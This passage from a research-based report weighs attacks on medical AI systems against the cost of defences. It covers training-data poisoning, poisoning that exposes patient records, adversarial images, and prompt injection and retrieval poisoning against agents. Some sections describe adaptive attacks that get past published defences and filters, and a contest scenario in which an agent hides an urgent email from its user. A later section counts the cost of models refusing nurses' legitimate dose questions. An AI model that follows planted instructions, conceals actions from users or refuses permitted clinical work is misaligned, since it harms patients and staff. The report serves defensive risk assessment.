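These tests miss the problem partly because errors on one narrow topic barely change the score. If the poisoned data concerns one drug and two of a test's 1,000 questions are about it, a model that gets both wrong loses only 0.2 percentage points. Multiple-choice tests also don't check the advice a model writes in its own words. A hospital could write its own questions about the treatments where an error would be most dangerous, but it would have to guess which treatments an attacker might target.

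The 4.8% increase is small next to the backdoor results, but it could affect any patient with the relevant condition. The increase might be smaller in a finished assistant, because instruction training would remove much of it if false medical claims behave like the company preferences that Graf and colleagues planted.

Alber and colleagues also tested a defence that checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and about four in five of the answers it flagged were harmful. The check doesn't depend on how a falsehood got into the model, so it could also catch unintentional errors. However, it can only check claims that the database covers.

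### Making other people's records easier to infer

Poisoning can also compromise people's privacy, even when the attacker has not altered their records. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) starts with a simple classifier that labels a case by majority vote among the five most similar cases in its training data. Suppose an attacker has a patient's record and wants to know whether the classifier trained on it. The attacker adds four copies of the record to the training data, two with the right diagnosis and two with a wrong one, plus a nearly identical record with the same wrong diagnosis.

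If the patient's real record is in the data, the five closest cases are that record and the four copies, and the right diagnosis wins by three votes to two. If it isn't, the nearly identical record takes the fifth place and the wrong diagnosis wins. The attacker can therefore learn with certainty whether the real record is in the data just by asking for a diagnosis.

A similar attack works on neural networks, although their predictions are not a simple count of votes. Tramèr and colleagues added mislabelled copies of a chosen image to the training data. If the original is absent from the training data, the model confidently learns the wrong label. If the correctly labelled original is also present, it looks like an exception, and the model's confidence in the right label shifts noticeably.

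For one picture of a ship, the unpoisoned models gave the correct label at least 99.98% confidence whether or not they had trained on the picture, so an attacker could not tell which models had. With 16 mislabelled copies added to the training data, confidence in the correct label was between 0.4% and 28.5% in models that had trained on the original and at most 2.4% in models that had not.

Adding eight copies of each of 250 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images to the training data raised the true positive rate of LiRA, the strong membership test, from 7% to 59% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If 1% of candidates are members, precision rises from about 41% to 86%. Images that were previously safe were affected most. For the 5% of images that were hardest to identify, four copies raised the true positive rate from 0.1%, no better than guessing, to 43%. A typical patient would therefore have little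 protection against an attacker who can poison the data.

Poisoning also reduced the computation the attack needed. With 16 copies, applying one confidence threshold to all images worked nearly as well as training 128 reference models, so an attacker could skip the most computationally demanding part of LiRA. Running all 250 attacks at once lowered the models' ordinary accuracy from 92% to 88%, but an attack on one person would barely affect it.

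Tramèr and colleagues obtained a similar result with text. They hid a random six-digit number in a language model's training data and ranked all possible numbers by the probability the model assigned them. A typical attack needed 9,018 guesses to reach the right number without poisoning, and 230 with 64 poisoned sentences.

They also considered two organisations, such as hospitals, that train a model together using encryption to hide their records from each other. If one deliberately mislabels its entire half of the data, the true positive rate for the other's records rises from 9% to 16%. The encryption still works as designed, but it doesn't control what data each partner contributes.

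The targeted attack is hard to carry out. The attacker must know the victim's record, or a very similar one, before training begins, add poisoned data to the same dataset, and be able to query the finished model. Differential privacy limits the damage because its guarantee holds for any dataset, including a poisoned one.

More recent attacks don't require the attacker to know the target record. Mamun, Doan and Zaree (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, used poisoning to make language models memorise a record the attacker had never seen, and extracted it in up to 100% of attempts. They also say a version of the attack gets past differential privacy. No attack can break a correctly implemented guarantee, so this would have to involve a large ε or a guarantee that doesn't cover the whole leaked secret.

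A hospital may also expose its data by fine-tuning a model that someone has already tampered with. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites an attack in which someone plants a backdoor in a general model before releasing it. After another organisation fine-tunes the model on its own data, the attacker uses the backdoor to extract that data through ordinary queries.

Poisoning training data can hide whether a model was trained on a particular text, as well as reveal it. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) altered training data so that membership tests gave wrong answers about a chosen text, which made existing tests perform well below random guessing. They also found a theoretical trade-off between a test's accuracy and its resistance to poisoning. A software supplier that had secretly trained on a hospital's records could use this method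 to make a membership test wrongly indicate that it hadn't.

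## Experiments that manipulate a running system's outputs

An attacker who can't reach the training data can still change the text or images a trained model receives. This doesn't change the model, so removing the altered input usually ends the problem. But the attack works immediately, and the attacker can often watch the result and try again.

### Altered images

Suppose the hospital has a model that classifies scans, and someone wants it to misread one. Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*, describe the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. If x is the image, y the right answer, f the model and J the loss, the attacker looks for a change δ that will

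maximise J(f(x + δ), y), with every part of δ between −ε and +ε

This attack changes the image to increase the loss, which training reduces by adjusting the weights. To get a particular wrong answer, such as "healthy", the attacker instead minimises the loss for that answer. The limit ε keeps the change inconspicuous. Colour images store the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 255, and in a common test each value can change by up to 4. An attacker who has the weights can calculate how changing each pixel affects the loss, alter the image slightly to raise it, and repeat.

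Researchers often run this test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four adversarially trained models on 1,000 randomly chosen images, using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Share of right answers lost |
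|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 41% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% | 33% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 24% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 22% |

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected results for 30 hardened ImageNet models, whose accuracy averaged 73.1% without an attack and 46.7% under one. Ordinary models of the same designs were 8.5 percentage points more accurate on unaltered images, but they have almost no resistance to attack. In *Latent Danger Zone* (2025), an attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against each of six ordinary ImageNet models, although it allowed changes to the images four times as large as those in *VanillaBench*.

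Hardening also protects only against the kind of change used in training. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two hardened models confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two models' answers. Each of the four models agreed with people about half the time, but this is weak evidence against them because two models that always disagree must average 50% between them. A fairer test used 17 hardened models that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. A hardened scan classifier could therefore still make mistakes that no radiologist would make.

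### Attackers who can only send queries

Attackers usually can't download a commercial model's weights. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports that attackers who see only the model's final answer typically need 10,000 to 50,000 queries to produce a chosen error. Providers often limit how many queries a user can send. The paper's attack first found a promising change to the image using CLIP, a publicly available model, and then refined it by querying the target. This reduced the average from 10,522 queries to 2,350, and half of the images took no more than 12. A query limit would therefore stop attackers who rely only on queries much more reliably than those who first prepare on a public model.

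Some altered images cause errors in commercial models that the attacker did not use to make them. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) tested this by asking GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to flag unsafe images in four categories. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the original images but only 9.1% of the altered ones, while Opus 4.8 detected 65.7% and 1.0%. In a separate test, the attacker tried to make GPT-5.5 describe a different picture from the one it was given. More reasoning didn't help. The attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% of the time with a lot of it.

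People may not notice the changes to an attacked image. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants judged about 32% of the altered images to be altered when changes were limited to 16 brightness steps. This figure would be more informative alongside the share of unaltered images that people judge to be altered.

### Physical objects

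An attacker who alters a road sign does not control the viewing distance, lighting or camera angle, and commercial systems contain more than a classifier. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions, but most did not carry over to other systems, and the overall success rate was much lower than academic tests had suggested.

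One likely reason is that many commercial systems store each sign they detect and its location. To hide a stop sign from such a system, an attacker may have to fool it throughout the car's approach, because a single correct reading could be enough for the system to store the sign. An experiment that scores each camera frame separately would not measure this effect. Storing signs might also make a fake sign more effective, since one wrong reading could persist.

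### Why planted instructions work

Language models receive instructions and data in one stream of text, so developers put markers around their own instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents, and train the model to give the developers' instructions priority. This priority is only a learned tendency, so a planted passage that looks enough like a legitimate instruction can override it.

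Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) saw this in *The Attacker Moves Second* when they attacked models specially trained to resist planted instructions. Most of their attacks imitated messages from the system's developers. Kapoor and colleagues describe attacks that hide the instructions in an image or a sound recording instead of text and pair it with a harmless question.

### Altered search collections

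An attacker can also mislead an assistant without giving it any instructions, by adding false information to the documents it searches. The search program usually uses an embedding model to pick the few passages closest in meaning to the question. The planted passage must therefore resemble the question closely enough for the search to select it, and the assistant must then use its false information in the answer. *ToxicRAG* (2026) treats an attack as successful only if both happen.

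PoisonedRAG, an attack published in 2025, divides each planted document into two parts, one to get the document retrieved and one to make the model give the attacker's chosen answer. According to *TRIS* (2026), five documents per question are enough for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time. A large collection offers little protection. *Divide and Doubt* (2026), which follows the same test design, used Wikipedia collections of 2.7 million and 5.2 million passages. Five planted documents make up fewer than two in a million passages in the smaller collection, but if the search returns only five passages, all five could be planted.

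Planted passages may do harm even if the model doesn't accept their claims, because they push out genuine evidence. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) studies this effect separately from whether the model follows the text's instructions or accepts its claims. The strict scoring in *Divide and Doubt* misses some of this harm because it counts an attack as successful only if the answer contains the attacker's claim and omits the correct one. For example, a reply that gave a nurse both the right dose and a wrong one would count as a failed attack.

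These experiments assume that the attacker can add documents and knows roughly what the user will ask. Both assumptions are plausible if the assistant searches the open web to answer common questions about a drug, but much less so if it searches only guidelines that the hospital's pharmacists have approved. The tests also focus on the targeted questions, so a high success rate doesn't mean that the assistant gets worse at answering other questions.

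### Two public contests

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a red-teaming contest, in which people attack systems to find weaknesses. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. They tried to make an agent break a stated policy, for example by revealing confidential data or taking a prohibited action, and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Indirect prompt injection had a success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. Its success rate for prohibited actions was 36.8%.

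*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The contest covered only indirect injection, and in most scenarios an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and concealed it in its reply. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A planted message makes the assistant mark an email about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

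The attacks succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants made Gemini misbehave at least once in each of the 37 scenarios of the main contest, and Opus in 13 of them. Agents that used tools such as email or booking systems were more vulnerable (4.8%) than those that operated a computer through its screen (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%).

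About 3.4% of attempts succeeded in the 2025 contest, almost the same rate as in 2026. The 2025 contest's overall success rate of 12.7% makes the later models look about four times as safe because it divides successes by user sessions instead of attempts. Even the per-attempt comparison is loose, because the 2026 contest used different scenarios and also required concealment.

Neither success rate measures how many legitimate tasks the agents completed. In the 2026 contest, the judges looked at the harmful action and the final reply. Completion would be hard to measure. In the email example, the user receives a tidy summary and may consider the job finished, although the most important message is missing.

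Attacks also carried over between models. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, never succeeded on Opus. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so an attacker may not need to know which model a hospital uses.

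Sixteen percent of the rerun attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, down from 45% against its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic later reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best result to date on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the contest.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Many defences look excellent because their developers test them on fixed collections of texts that fooled earlier models. The developers may have trained the defences on similar texts, and these tests leave out the new attacks a real attacker will try after failing.

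Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt. An automated attacker wrote candidate texts, tried them on the defended system, scored the results and used the best texts to write the next batch. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Attacks on two defences that emphasise the user's request had success rates as low as 1% on a fixed test and above 95% when the attacker adapted. For a model trained to ignore planted instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

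Filters that scan text for attacks did little better. The adaptive attacks evaded three of the four tested filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office messages, so a filter strict enough to block them would also block legitimate ones. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

These percentages measure whether a long search eventually finds an attack that works, so they aren't comparable with the contests' rates per attempt. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power, and in the tests against filters, the attacker saw a confidence score after every try. Someone sending a poisoned referral letter to a hospital would rarely get such feedback. But if the hospital used a filter that anyone can download, the attacker could test the letter on their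 own copy first.

In this study, the automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. More than 500 people took part, so a typical person wouldn't necessarily beat the program. Automated attackers have also improved. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find attacks and ran it against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the environment from the 2026 contest. It found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people. Anyone with a similar model can mount adaptive attacks with less effort, but developers can also use one to test their products far more thoroughly before release.

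OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 show the difference between the two kinds of test. The security company NeuralTrust points out that the Sol and Terra versions had a perfect score on known attacks that arrive through connectors, which link the model to services such as email. In an August update reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, direct attacks written by GPT-Red succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, a third version. The known attacks and the indirect ones probably also differed in their scenarios, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference in success rates.

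The same pattern appears in jailbreaks, where users try to get forbidden answers for themselves. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests, with hundreds of thousands of attempts. Disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked. Most successes came from attacks that revised the request after each refusal.

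### Low rates and repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts in the 2026 contest. At that rate, 200 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. One success may be enough to cause harm if it sends out a patient's chart.

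The assumption of independence matters a great deal, however, and two sets of published results can be used to check it. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a Gray Swan benchmark that used very strong attacks. VentureBeat gives figures from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 system card for an agent that operates a computer through its screen and has no extra safeguards. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to the success rate for one attempt.

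| Model | Attempts | Success rate for one attempt | Measured chance of at least one success | Chance if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 100 | 4.7% | 63.0% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 200 | 17.8% | 78.6% | over 99.9% |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts but greatly overstates the risk for 100 or 200, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works one time in ten in 5% of situations and never works in the rest. Its average success rate is 0.5%, but 200 attempts in one randomly chosen situation have only about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. If the attacker instead tries once in each of 200 randomly chosen situations, the chance is 63% again. The formula is therefore more accurate for an attacker who plants text where many assistants will read it than for one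 who keeps attacking the same assistant.

Learning from failures increases the risk of a successful attack, because later attempts may be better than earlier ones. In the 2026 contest, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the participants had not run out of working attacks by the end.

The attack success rate also depends on which attacks are used. For Opus 4.5, it was 0.5% across everything the contestants tried, 2.5% for the collection of attacks that had already worked on some model, and 4.7% for the strong attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark. A hospital's rate would depend on who attacks it and how skilled they are, so none of these figures is its true rate.

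### What the test environments leave out

In a typical test, the agent already has a tool that can do the harm, so the results can overstate the risk for systems with fewer tools. A hospital assistant that can only read one chart and write a summary can't email the chart to anyone, even if it follows a malicious instruction. Results can also differ greatly between environments for the same model. In VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. Tests can also understate the harm, since an assistant with access to a whole mailbox could do more damage than a test agent with a few invented messages.

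Live products often have further protections around the model. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists user confirmation, cleaning of web links, and rules about which tools the assistant may use one after another. Google simulates attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with a given defence switched on and then off. These simulations are more relevant to a hospital than tests of the model alone, but Gavish gives no success rates. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's safeguards lowered the chance that an attack would succeed within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

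Human approval should prevent many harmful actions, but only if the person recognises the problem. A clinician asked to approve an email to an unfamiliar address has a good chance of noticing, but nobody has to approve a false summary before it is shown. Most tests also lack monitoring. A contestant can fail 199 times without consequences, whereas a hospital might block a sender after a few suspicious messages.

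Attackers in the 2026 contest also had the advantage of being able to read the whole conversation before writing their text and knowing exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They didn't test attacks that continue over several turns and respond to what the agent does, which could be more effective.

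Costs are harder to judge. Nasr and colleagues note that one well-known automated method needs about 256,000 queries to tune one 20-token phrase, which would be expensive and conspicuous against a commercial service. Human attackers may be cheaper, since the 2026 contest's prize pool of $40,000 came to less than $5 per successful attack. However, participants presumably also took part for interest or reputation, and real criminals would need time to learn about their target.

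The risk to a hospital also depends on how many attacks reach its assistant. If the assistant reads one document a day that contains a planted instruction, and 0.5% of those instructions work, the hospital can expect about one successful attack every 200 days. If it reads one such document a year, the hospital can expect about one successful attack every 200 years.

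## What protection costs in usefulness

How much protection a hospital should add to its AI assistant depends on how often it expects attacks to succeed and how much the defences worsen the assistant's performance in normal use.

### Private training, step by step

In ordinary training, the algorithm takes a batch of examples, works out a gradient for each, and moves the weights by the average. DP-SGD, the usual private method, adds two steps. It first clips the gradients, which means scaling down any that are longer than a fixed limit C, so that no example can pull the weights further than that. It then adds random noise in proportion to C, to hide the pull of any one example. With B examples in a batch, each update is based on

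(sum of the clipped gradients + noise of size σ × C) / B

where σ sets the strength of the noise. The noise is the same size however many examples the batch contains, so larger batches dilute it.

Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters that it released in 2025. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* that each training batch held about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. In a separate announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) advise developers who want privacy to train a much smaller model, with much larger batches, than they otherwise would. Comparing models of equal size therefore understates the loss in usefulness, because the same computing budget could have trained a larger model without privacy protection.

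The table shows the percentage of questions that VaultGemma answered correctly on four standard tests, alongside the scores of an ordinary Google model of the same size and a version of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
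| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| SIQA (everyday social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |

VaultGemma fell furthest behind Gemma 3 on the test that depends most on remembering facts. Privacy probably doesn't account for the whole gap, since VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 design and data. Sinha and McKenna conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier.

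In return, VaultGemma showed no detectable memorisation. Google ran the 50-token test on about a million training passages and found no exact or approximate copies, while every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some.

VaultGemma's formal guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. It protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may be part of a document or several short documents packed together, rather than all of one person's data. Google included some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy separately, so the bound on ε rises to 14 for a short document that appears in seven sequences. Sinha and McKenna say that protecting each user would be better where developers know whose data is whose, as a hospital does.

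*JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, reports that the company has privately fine-tuned larger models, with several billion parameters. The paper's example of private pretraining is still VaultGemma.

### More false statements

Noise can also make a model make more false claims. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, asked models to write Wikipedia articles, then used another model to split each article into claims and check them against the real article. On AI topics, 43.2% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B. On science topics, the figures were 39.5% and 50.4%. GPT-2 scored 39.1% on the science topics, although the real articles appeared only after its training ended.

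They also fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles that were not in its training data. The guarantee covered passages of 512 tokens.

| Fine-tuning | Correct claims on AI topics | Correct claims on science topics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

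At ε = 8, private fine-tuning kept about a third of the improvement on science topics and none of it on AI topics. Measuring perplexity would not have revealed this loss, because the private models often scored better on it than the ordinary model while making more false claims.

Five graduate students checked a sample of the AI articles by hand. Among the better articles, they found that the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the claims from the model with ε = 16, so the automatic scores don't seem to exaggerate the damage.

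In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on made-up facts. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With enough noise to bring ε to 13 or less, it failed to learn even facts that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. The experiment used only 30 facts, though. A hospital with millions of notes could use larger batches, which would reduce the effect of the noise.

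### Whether clipping or noise does the damage

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured the two steps of private training separately. They fine-tuned four small models in three ways: normally, with clipping only, and with clipping plus noise at ε = 5. The training data contained email addresses and phone numbers that appeared between 1 and 50 times. An attacker who knew the text before each address or number then tried to make the model produce that address or number.

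The table shows accuracy on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and the share recovered of details that had appeared 50 times. Guessing on MNLI would score about 33%.

| Model | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, clipping | Accuracy, clipping and noise | Recovered, normal | Recovered, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.8% | 80.7% | 47.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.5% | 86.3% | 73.8% | 100% | 100% |
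| Gemma 3 1B | 74.6% | 78.3% | 58.0% | 61.7% | 83.3% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 54.1% | 63.9% | 32.4% | 45.8% | 45.0% |

With noise added, the attacker recovered nothing from any model, but accuracy was 13 to 31 percentage points lower than after normal fine-tuning. Clipping alone caused almost no loss of accuracy and often improved it. It also considerably reduced recovery of details that appeared less often. For Llama, recovery of details that appeared ten times fell from 64% to 2%. Clipping did not protect details that appeared 50 times, and Gemma 3 leaked more with clipping than without it.

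VaultGemma was pretrained privately, but that privacy did not extend to the data used to fine-tune it. After normal fine-tuning, it revealed nearly half of the details that appeared 50 times in that data, and after private fine-tuning it did no better than guessing on the MNLI benchmark.

Better training settings can reduce the loss in usefulness. When Noor and colleagues chose the settings separately for each model, Gemma 3 lost 8 points instead of 17 on MNLI at ε = 5, although Llama still lost 32. Raising ε from 3 to 8 changed the score on this test by about two points or less, so a hospital wouldn't gain much by loosening the guarantee within that range.

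The guarantee in these experiments covers one training example. For a phone number that appears in 50 examples, ε is formally 250, which guarantees practically no privacy. The attack still failed, but the attacker took only the model's most probable answer or ten random ones, so a more persistent attacker might have recovered something.

### Classifiers that resist altered images

Bunzel compared adversarially trained models with ordinary ones of the same or similar design on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 categories instead of ten), and ImageNet.

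| Images | Hardened models, unaltered images | Hardened models, attacked images | Accuracy given up on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The CIFAR figures are less exact, because for many models Bunzel had to use the accuracy of a related design. Counting only exact matches, the loss in accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points. All the ImageNet comparisons use exact matches. The most robust ImageNet model scored 78.8% on unaltered images and 62.1% under attack, close to the best of the four that Reznik and colleagues tested.

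These averages give a rough idea of when hardening is worthwhile. Suppose an attacker has altered a share q of the images that a system receives, and an ordinary model gets all of those wrong. Hardening gains 46.7 points on the altered images and loses 8.5 points on the rest, so it increases overall accuracy only if

46.7 × q > 8.5 × (1 − q)

which requires q to be above about 15%. A hospital is very unlikely to receive that many altered scans. But an error that an attacker has chosen may be much worse than an ordinary one. If it does 100 times as much harm, hardening pays off once about 0.2% of the images are altered.

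Hardening a classifier against adversarial examples can also make it leak more about its training data. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) tested six hardening methods in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, and all six made membership inference easier. They measured the attacker's advantage, which is twice the amount by which the attack's accuracy exceeds 50%. Hardening multiplied this advantage by up to 3.5 on CIFAR-10 and up to 4.5 on a face dataset.

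*Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) explains the likely reason. Adversarial training makes the model's answer stable in a small region around each training image, but this stability doesn't fully carry over to new images, so the training images are easier to distinguish from new ones. In one example from Song and colleagues, a hardened CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 99% of its training images and 87% of new ones, compared with 100% and 95% for an ordinary model.

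A later study, *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (2022), tested the finding by assessing each image separately, and again found significantly more leakage from hardened models. Most of the increase came from images that an ordinary model would not have memorised, while images already at high risk were little affected. In a hospital, mainly typical patients would therefore lose protection.

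The hardened model's 12-point gap counts as overfitting by Jebreel and colleagues' standard, so methods that reduce overfitting might also reduce this side effect.

### False alarms and blocked actions

Filters don't change the model's weights, so they reduce usefulness by blocking legitimate requests. If attacks are rare, even a fairly accurate filter raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of normal requests. In 100,000 requests, it catches 0.9 attacks on average and raises about 1,000 false alarms. For one false alarm per attack caught, it could flag only about 1 normal request in 111,000.

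ChatEHR had 23,000 sessions in its first three months at Stanford. If each session counted as one request, this filter would have wrongly flagged about 230 of them, and the hospital could have expected roughly one attack a year. Staff who investigate hundreds of false alarms for every real attack may well start to ignore the alerts.

False alarms become more likely when an assistant reads many documents. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents and its errors are independent, a 50-document task has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Clinical text may be especially prone to false alarms because it is full of real instructions. An instruction for a patient to stop a blood thinner five days before surgery looks a little like a planted command.

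The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes several responses in its Gemini assistant. If a filter flags some of the files or emails Gemini is reading, Gemini leaves out the unsafe content and answers from the rest. If it flags all of them, Gemini withholds the answer. Gemini also removes suspicious links and can tell the user that it has blocked something. A missing link is a minor nuisance, but a summary that leaves out a discharge letter could be dangerous if the clinician doesn't notice. Google's description doesn't give the rate at which harmless files trigger these responses.

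Refusals reduce usefulness in a similar way. A model that has learned to refuse questions about lethal doses may refuse a nurse who is treating an overdose. If it refuses 1% of legitimate questions, hospital staff who ask 1,000 legitimate questions a day will have ten refused, even if nobody is trying to misuse the model.

Limiting an agent's permissions reduces its usefulness by a more predictable amount. If the hospital stops its assistant from sending email, the assistant can't finish any task that ends with an email. If a fifth of its tasks end that way, it can complete at most 80% of its tasks. One compromise is to ask the user for confirmation, as Google does for risky actions such as deleting calendar events. The assistant can still finish the task, but the user has to spend time checking each action, and someone who approves dozens of harmless actions a day may stop reading the requests.

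A hospital can measure all of these losses in usefulness by giving the assistant the same ordinary tasks with and without the defence and comparing how many it completes.

### Removing repeated text

Removing duplicates from the training data reduces a model's usefulness much less than adding noise does. Noor and colleagues' results suggest that it can work well. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 repeatedly, changing only how often the same 50 details appeared. The attacker recovered none of the details that appeared once, 36% of those that appeared five times, and 90% of those that appeared ten times.

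However, details that appeared in only one training example were not always safe. When the training settings were chosen to make each model as useful as possible, the attacker recovered 30% of these details from Gemma 3, though this figure varied considerably between training runs. With noise, the attacker recovered none.

Ordinary deduplication removes repeated passages but can leave a fact that recurs in different passages. A patient's phone number may appear in 40 hospital notes, none of which duplicates another. The hospital would have to find and replace the number itself, which takes more work and can miss numbers in unusual formats.

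Deduplication can also make a model less useful. Developers sometimes repeat good documents deliberately, as Google did with VaultGemma. Models recall facts better when those facts appear more often in the training data. A hospital would want the correct dose of a common drug to appear many times in its model's training data.

### Whether strong privacy is worth its cost

Jebreel and colleagues consider membership inference a weak threat to classifiers. They point out that in healthcare even a 1% drop in performance can have serious consequences, particularly for diagnosing rare diseases. They would rather change the data than add noise. For example, a model could be trained on only a sample of the population, so that nobody can be sure a given person is included.

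*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that standard methods of preventing overfitting removed much of the attack's apparent advantage without reducing the model's accuracy. Starting from a model already trained on other data had a similar effect. A hospital with a well-trained classifier may therefore get considerable practical protection without losing accuracy.

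The argument is much weaker for fine-tuned language models, where the attacks are strong. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on six datasets. Without noise, their strongest attack had an average AUC of 0.98 on datasets unlike the model's original training data and 1.00 on similar ones. With noise at ε = 8, the averages fell to 0.73 and 0.78.

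Those figures may overstate the remaining leakage. At ε = 0.1, the attack's AUC still averaged 0.61 and 0.64, although a correct guarantee at that level limits it to roughly 0.55. Marek and colleagues report the best result from a search over attack settings, which may explain some of the excess.

A model can also be vulnerable to extraction even when membership attacks on it are weak. In Noor and colleagues' main experiment, a membership attack on the normally fine-tuned Gemma 3 had an AUC of only 0.51, barely better than guessing. Yet the attacker could recover 62% of the details that appeared 50 times. Only 80 of the 800 details appeared that often, so they had little effect on the average. A hospital that decided against adding noise because of the membership result would have exposed the patients whose details appear most often in its records.

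Very weak noise, like the ε = 100 that defeated Jawad and colleagues' attack, might be a reasonable compromise. If it reduces accuracy only slightly, a hospital might accept it as protection against currently known attacks, but the formal guarantee would not protect its patients against better ones.

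## Tests that extracted training data from commercial models

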